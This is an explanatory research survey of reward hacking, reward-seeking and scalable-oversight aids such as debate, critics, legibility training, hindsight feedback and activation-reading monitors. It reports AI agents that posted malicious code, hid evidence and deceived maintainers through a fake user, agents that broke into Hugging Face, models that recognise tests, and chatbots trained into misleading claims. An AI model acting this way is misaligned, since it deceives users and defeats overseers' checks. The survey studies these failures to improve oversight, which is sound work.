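Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily end up wanting reward, as some researchers had assumed it must. In the training methods he considered, including those commonly used for RLHF, reward is a number the algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation led to a high-scoring action. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may come to seek pizza without ever thinking about the reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only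 if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He predicted that training would not produce agents that mainly value reward.

One of Turner's reasons was that training can only strengthen thoughts about reward that an agent already has, and an agent that starts from nothing has none. But language models are trained on text about reward and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since withdrawn this reason and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect it to emerge from ordinary training.

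The o3 results count against the idea that a trained model has no use for beliefs about its grader. They don't refute Turner, because reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues use the term, is a matter of degree and doesn't require reward to be the model's main goal. A model might consider the grader's preferences because they are usually a good guide to doing the task well, or because a high score serves some other aim.

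Two of the tests come close to the choice in Turner's definition. With documents about a grader who rewards honesty, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise, even though that meant giving up the means to finish a task the leadership wanted done. In the toy environment, it sometimes gave the wrong kind of number to get a hinted reward. Neither result shows the reliable preference across many kinds of task that his definition requires. The first could also come from a preference for honesty itself, and the second from treating the hint as an instruction. A 2024 Anthropic experiment by Denison and colleagues gives Turner's position some support. A model trained on milder exploits had the chance to rewrite its own reward function and did so in well under 1% of trials.

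Christiano is much more worried. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'*, a Forbes Australia report, that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them, though this is Field's wording and not a quotation. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its challenge, hid the evidence, and used a fake user to persuade the code's maintainers that the request was reasonable.

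That is serious misconduct but weak evidence that models learn to aim at the grader, because an agent that cared only about completing the challenge could also have deceived the people who stood in its way. Another of Christiano's claims is closer to the research. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested", and reports that he thinks they already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. The o3 run supports this. During capabilities training, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. This doesn't tell us whether a takeover is likely within three years.

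In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that training can't have rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have done it because they were pursuing high scores. But a general habit of persisting until a task is done could also lead to new kinds of break-in. Repeating the evaluation with copies of the agents that hold different beliefs about the scoring would help distinguish the two explanations.

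The dispute affects how much developers can expect from better graders. In the notes to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A better grader rewards fewer wrong answers, whatever the model's reasons for giving them. But if the model is reward-seeking, its good behaviour may last only as long as it expects that grader to be checking.

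## Experiments that give evaluators more help or more information

Stronger graders, rubric dropout and penalties for agreement change how developers calculate the reward. Developers can also keep the same evaluator and give them more information, such as a list of possible errors, a simulation of an answer's consequences, or a description of the model's internal activity. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't judge well unaided.

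Xing's model of attention implies that such an aid helps to the extent that it makes evaluators pay more attention to comparisons where something important is easy to miss. But it can also change their defaults, the part of their choice that doesn't depend on quality. A fluent critique might make evaluators more confident in their verdicts without making them more accurate.

### Testing aids on problems that experts can solve

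To measure whether an aid works, researchers need problems that the evaluators can't judge but someone else can. Cotra proposed such a design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022 under the name sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts judge the problems with and without the aid, and experts supply the reference answers. The result is the share of the gap that the aid closes:

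$$\frac{\text{aided accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}$$

If non-experts score 55% alone and 70% with the aid, and experts score 90%, the aid has closed 15/35 of the gap, or 43%.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of help, though. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it is hard to help judges who can see the output of an AI system they know is usually right. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time. A judge who accepts every answer is 80% accurate, while one who accepts 75% of the correct answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones is only 75% accurate. Yet the first judge's verdicts are useless for training, because correct and wrong answers get the same reward. The second judge gives correct answers an average reward of 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25.

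Sandwiching can't measure evaluators' accuracy on problems where no expert can supply the answer. Researchers can test an aid on problems that experts can solve and assume that it works as well on harder ones, but an AI critic's own mistakes may also become harder to notice as the problems get harder. Even when an expert can supply an answer, the test counts it as a mistake if a non-expert with an aid correctly disagrees.

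Many recent experiments use mathematics or programming tasks, where a program can check the answer, and use a weaker AI model in place of a non-expert evaluator. Developers have the least need for evaluation aids on such tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that a developer who had correct answers would simply train on them.

### Critics that point out errors

An AI critic reads an answer and describes its flaws. This can make up for an evaluator's lack of expertise or attention, because checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise the early evidence in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for code in 2024. The critics also reported problems that did not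 exist. In McAleese's study, people working with a critic raised fewer of these false alarms than the critic did alone.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether a more capable model makes oversight easier therefore depends on which of these two abilities improves faster.

### Debate over a text the judge can't see

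In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that each side would expose the other's errors. In their image classification experiments, the debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately.

Many later experiments used QuALITY, the reading questions from Wen and colleagues' study. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge could not. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported clear gains with AI debaters. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

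Judges gain less from debate when they can read the passage themselves. If the passage is hidden, debate can help just by quoting the relevant sentences to the judge. A judge who has the whole text can find those sentences without the debaters, and benefits only if the arguments help them reason about it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems without hiding anything from the judge, and found smaller gains over consultancy. The gains with hidden passages are evidence that debate helps an evaluator who observes too little, but much weaker evidence that it helps one who has read every line of a program and doesn't understand it.

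The design of some early comparisons also favoured debate, because the researchers often told the consultant which answer to defend, including wrong ones. A judge who hears only a capable advocate for a wrong answer will do badly, but developers who want an honest consultant can let it choose which answer to defend.

Theorists also worry that debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. A dishonest debater might win with one if the opponent can't show where the error is. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a variant of debate to reduce this risk.

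### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested critics with newer models and fairer rules. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, the judge also received a response from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. No model had to defend an assigned position, and the judge could see everything.

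| Task | Stronger model / judge | Gain from the critic (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked the solution itself (without critic → with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
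| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges checked less themselves once a critic was present and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to learn from them.

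The researchers conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims. This is plausible, but neither condition held in either of the unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of one condition alone would have removed the benefit. The experiment also covered only five pairings, and the size of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the first pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3.

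Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for its mistake. Most of the critics' errors were failures to object rather than invented objections. A second consultant arguing for its own solution did not help as much as the critic, so the benefit didn't come simply from using more computing power.

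A single critique was enough, since further rounds in which the two sides answered each other left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. However, these critics were not trained against the judge, and a critic that learns what the judge believes may behave differently.

The benefit may also shrink as the supervised model improves. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. For a given difference in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised model grew stronger.

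### Debate with human judges

Debate can help human judges more than weak AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded each judge's beliefs beforehand to avoid crediting the debate with knowledge the judge already had. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models did not gain comparably in most settings, and some became less accurate. The paper says the human benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is not evidence of a carry-over.

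*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studies people who already hold strong opinions. They judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing AI systems argue. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The two papers' results differ on whether people or AI models use a debate better, possibly because the AI judges in the first paper were deliberately weak.

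In both experiments, the arguments came from models that had not been trained to persuade these particular judges. Costello and colleagues' participants believed a conspiracy theory more after a model argued for it, and training a debater on its win rate rewards it for becoming that persuasive. The opponent is the safeguard against this, so the outcome depends on whether the honest debater improves as fast as the dishonest one.

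### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests this during reinforcement learning. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only for measurement.

The same policy trained in both roles at once, and each debate went as follows:

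1. As the generator, it reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers collect eight verdicts per solution.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

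In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. The policy's reward rose, but its accuracy rose and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness. With the critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

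The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. This calculation is the same as in sandwiching, except that an answer checker replaces the expert. Peak accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, and the researchers consider the slower decline after the peak more important, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

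That decline may be slower partly because the policy with a critic had been trained less to satisfy the judge by the same step. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. These changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic were useless, although they don't obviously explain the higher peak.

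The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to hacking of the judge by default.

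This is unsurprising because, when a solution is correct, the critic can raise its reward only by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. Near the peak, about three quarters of the solutions were correct. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward still increased with every vote against them.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with less encouraging results. Their generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. They used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that these differences matter, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

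A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but a round of rebuttal by the generator compensated for this. Rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but they may matter more in training, where a critic has time to learn which false objections work and the generator needs a chance to answer them. When the researchers instead rewarded critics for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critics improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was erratic and hard to persuade.

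### Answers that are quick to check

Evaluators with little time benefit from answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to produce such answers, using a "prover–verifier game" on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, then trains either in a helpful role, where it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or in a sneaky role, where it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers repeat the cycle, so the verifier learns to catch the latest sneaky solutions.

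Rewarding only correct final answers made the solutions harder to check. That reward doesn't favour clear explanations, so the model can drop steps that a reader needs. Training in the game made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people with limited time to judge correctly, but it made the sneaky prover's solutions harder, so the same procedure can also train a model to write convincing mistakes. The programs written by Wen and colleagues' model had also become harder to judge correctly, though nobody had asked for that.

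The verifier can only learn from problems with known answers, so the method has the same limit as sandwiching. Elasky and colleagues also note that the method trains for legible reasoning, not for true conclusions. A clear explanation helps a reader find a mistake in the steps, but it may not help with a false premise that the reader can't check.

Developers can also save time by having evaluators read an AI system's critique instead of the work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a very small trial of this. Four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread may not mean better agreement, because all four people had read the same selection of strengths and weaknesses. One participant who went back to the manuscript worried that the critique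 might be biased. When asked to assess its own critique, the AI system gave it an 8 and found no faults.

With four raters and one paper, chance could explain the difference. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, because errors from a shared critique don't cancel out across evaluators the way independent errors partly do.

### Feedback after the outcome

Some information doesn't exist yet when the evaluator gives a rating. Someone who receives shopping advice can't know whether it was good until the product arrives. *RLHS* describes the difference in terms of whose beliefs determine the value of the advice. Let $U(s)$ be the user's utility if the true situation is $s$. Then

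$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation and $P$ is the prediction of a separate simulator that hasn't seen the conversation. An immediate rating reflects $V_{\text{foresight}}$, and the chatbot can raise that by changing $b$.

Suppose a television has a 30% chance of meeting the customer's requirement. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot is honest about the risk, the customer buys nothing. If it makes the customer 95% sure that the television is suitable, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the lie earns a higher immediate rating than honesty. Hindsight ratings reverse that order because the simulator uses the actual 30% chance, which makes the purchase worth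 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average.

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because they couldn't ethically let thousands of people make bad purchases. During training on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true utility fell below zero. During training with simulated outcomes, both rose. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses.

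The effect also spread beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the untrained Llama 3 averaged 0.44. After training on shopping conversations alone, it scored 0.43 with immediate ratings and 0.50 with simulated outcomes. A measure of sycophancy moved in the same directions, but by less than 0.02 in either case.

The researchers argue that errors in the simulator give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because nothing it says affects them. This is right about false claims, but the chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys. If the simulator predicts that a product suits 80% of customers when it suits 40%, recommending it earns a reward of 0.6 in training, although its true value is −0.2. The chatbot could therefore learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. Shopping is also an easy case, because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has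 the right resolution. Advice about a career or an investment may take years to prove good or bad, and the researchers accept that more complicated situations will need other forms of simulation.

### What the model claims and what it believes

A model that misleads its users may still have accurate information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the shopping chatbots. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. For each product, the researchers controlled what information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted, then recorded how often it claimed the product had that feature.

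| What the chatbot was told | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Assuming the three situations are equally common, the share of claims that matched the chatbot's information fell from about 71% to 44%. The researchers describe the training as RLHF, but the ratings came from an AI model playing the customer, as in *RLHS*.

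To compare claims with beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. The claim $y$ is 1 if the model asserted the statement to the customer and 0 if it denied it. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. A model that always says what it believes has a correlation near 1 and an index near 0. A model that always says the opposite also has an index near 0, because its claims still depend on the truth. The index approaches 1 when the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs.

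Training changed the model's claims much more than its beliefs. The model mostly still had the right information when asked in the multiple-choice format, but it had become less likely to report it in its claims. Where the model still has the information, the remedy is a reward that doesn't favour hiding it or a method of reading it out, rather than better knowledge. Multiple-choice answers are outputs too, so a model could also learn to distort them. They are a reasonable measure of belief here mainly because the training never rewarded or punished them.

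The same paper classifies subtler ways to mislead, such as paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out the risk. Evaluators can't consistently penalise such rhetoric if they can't reliably recognise it, and human raters hardly agreed on which answers contained it. Their reliability coefficient was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance.

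### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for extracting information from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Anthropic trains two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the explanation has to carry information about the activation.

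No person judges the explanations, so the method avoids the problem with human labels in ARC's vault thought experiment. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. They found that the explanations became more informative anyway.

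Anthropic tested the method in an auditing game, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor had to identify the motivation without access to the training data that had created it. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the explanations and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

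The explanations also gave evaluators information they could not have got from the model's answers. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% in a sample of real conversations. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations referred to avoiding detection.

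However, the explanations can be wrong. They sometimes mention details that don't appear in the conversation, which a reader can check. They may also contain similar errors about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also requires too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

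A probe, the small classifier that Wen and colleagues tried, takes far fewer resources to run, but theirs barely beat chance at detecting their model's wrong answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit their reward, and probes that detect it in real time. Both results may hold, because a model's internal activity can differ between tasks where it cheats and tasks where it doesn't, even if it doesn't differ between wrong and right answers. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

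Developers may soon depend more on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. But many monitoring techniques are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

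If developers subtracted reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating, training would discourage the cheating that the monitor detects, but it would also favour any internal activity that the monitor misclassifies as innocent.

### Gains under optimisation pressure

An aid that works on ordinary outputs may fail once a model trains against the evaluator who uses it, because training favours whatever errors the aid misses. Only some of the experiments tested this:

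| Aid | Gain | Evaluator | Did a model train against the aided evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, without training | 7 to 16 macro-F1 points in three pairings, none in two | AI | No |
| Debate on COVID-19 claims | 6.9% in accuracy | People | No |
| Debate during training | 2.1 points in peak accuracy and a slower decline | AI | Yes |
| Training for legibility | Solutions that people could check more accurately | AI in training, people afterwards | Yes |
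| Feedback after simulated outcomes | True utility of 0.43 instead of −0.16 | AI in training, people afterwards | Yes |
| Text from activations | 12–15% of audits solved instead of under 3% | AI | No |

The gains are measured on different scales, so their sizes don't show which aid is best. Debate during training gained only 2.1 points, but in one of the hardest tests, in which both the generator and the critic spent the whole run learning to influence the judge.

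In all three experiments with training, the feedback came from an AI model rather than from people using an aid. It is therefore unknown whether a critic would have prevented the rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues measured. An AI judge that favours long critiques may fail in different ways from a teacher who has three minutes to search a passage.

Two of the three also used reliable information during training. The shopping simulator could draw on a table of product features, and the small verifier learned from problems with known answers. Debate training needed neither, which makes it the most relevant to tasks that nobody can check. But the researchers still needed correct answers to confirm that their word limits worked. On a task such as open-ended research, developers would still notice if a critic won every debate. If the two sides won about equally often, though, developers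 would have no answer key for checking whether the judge was choosing well.
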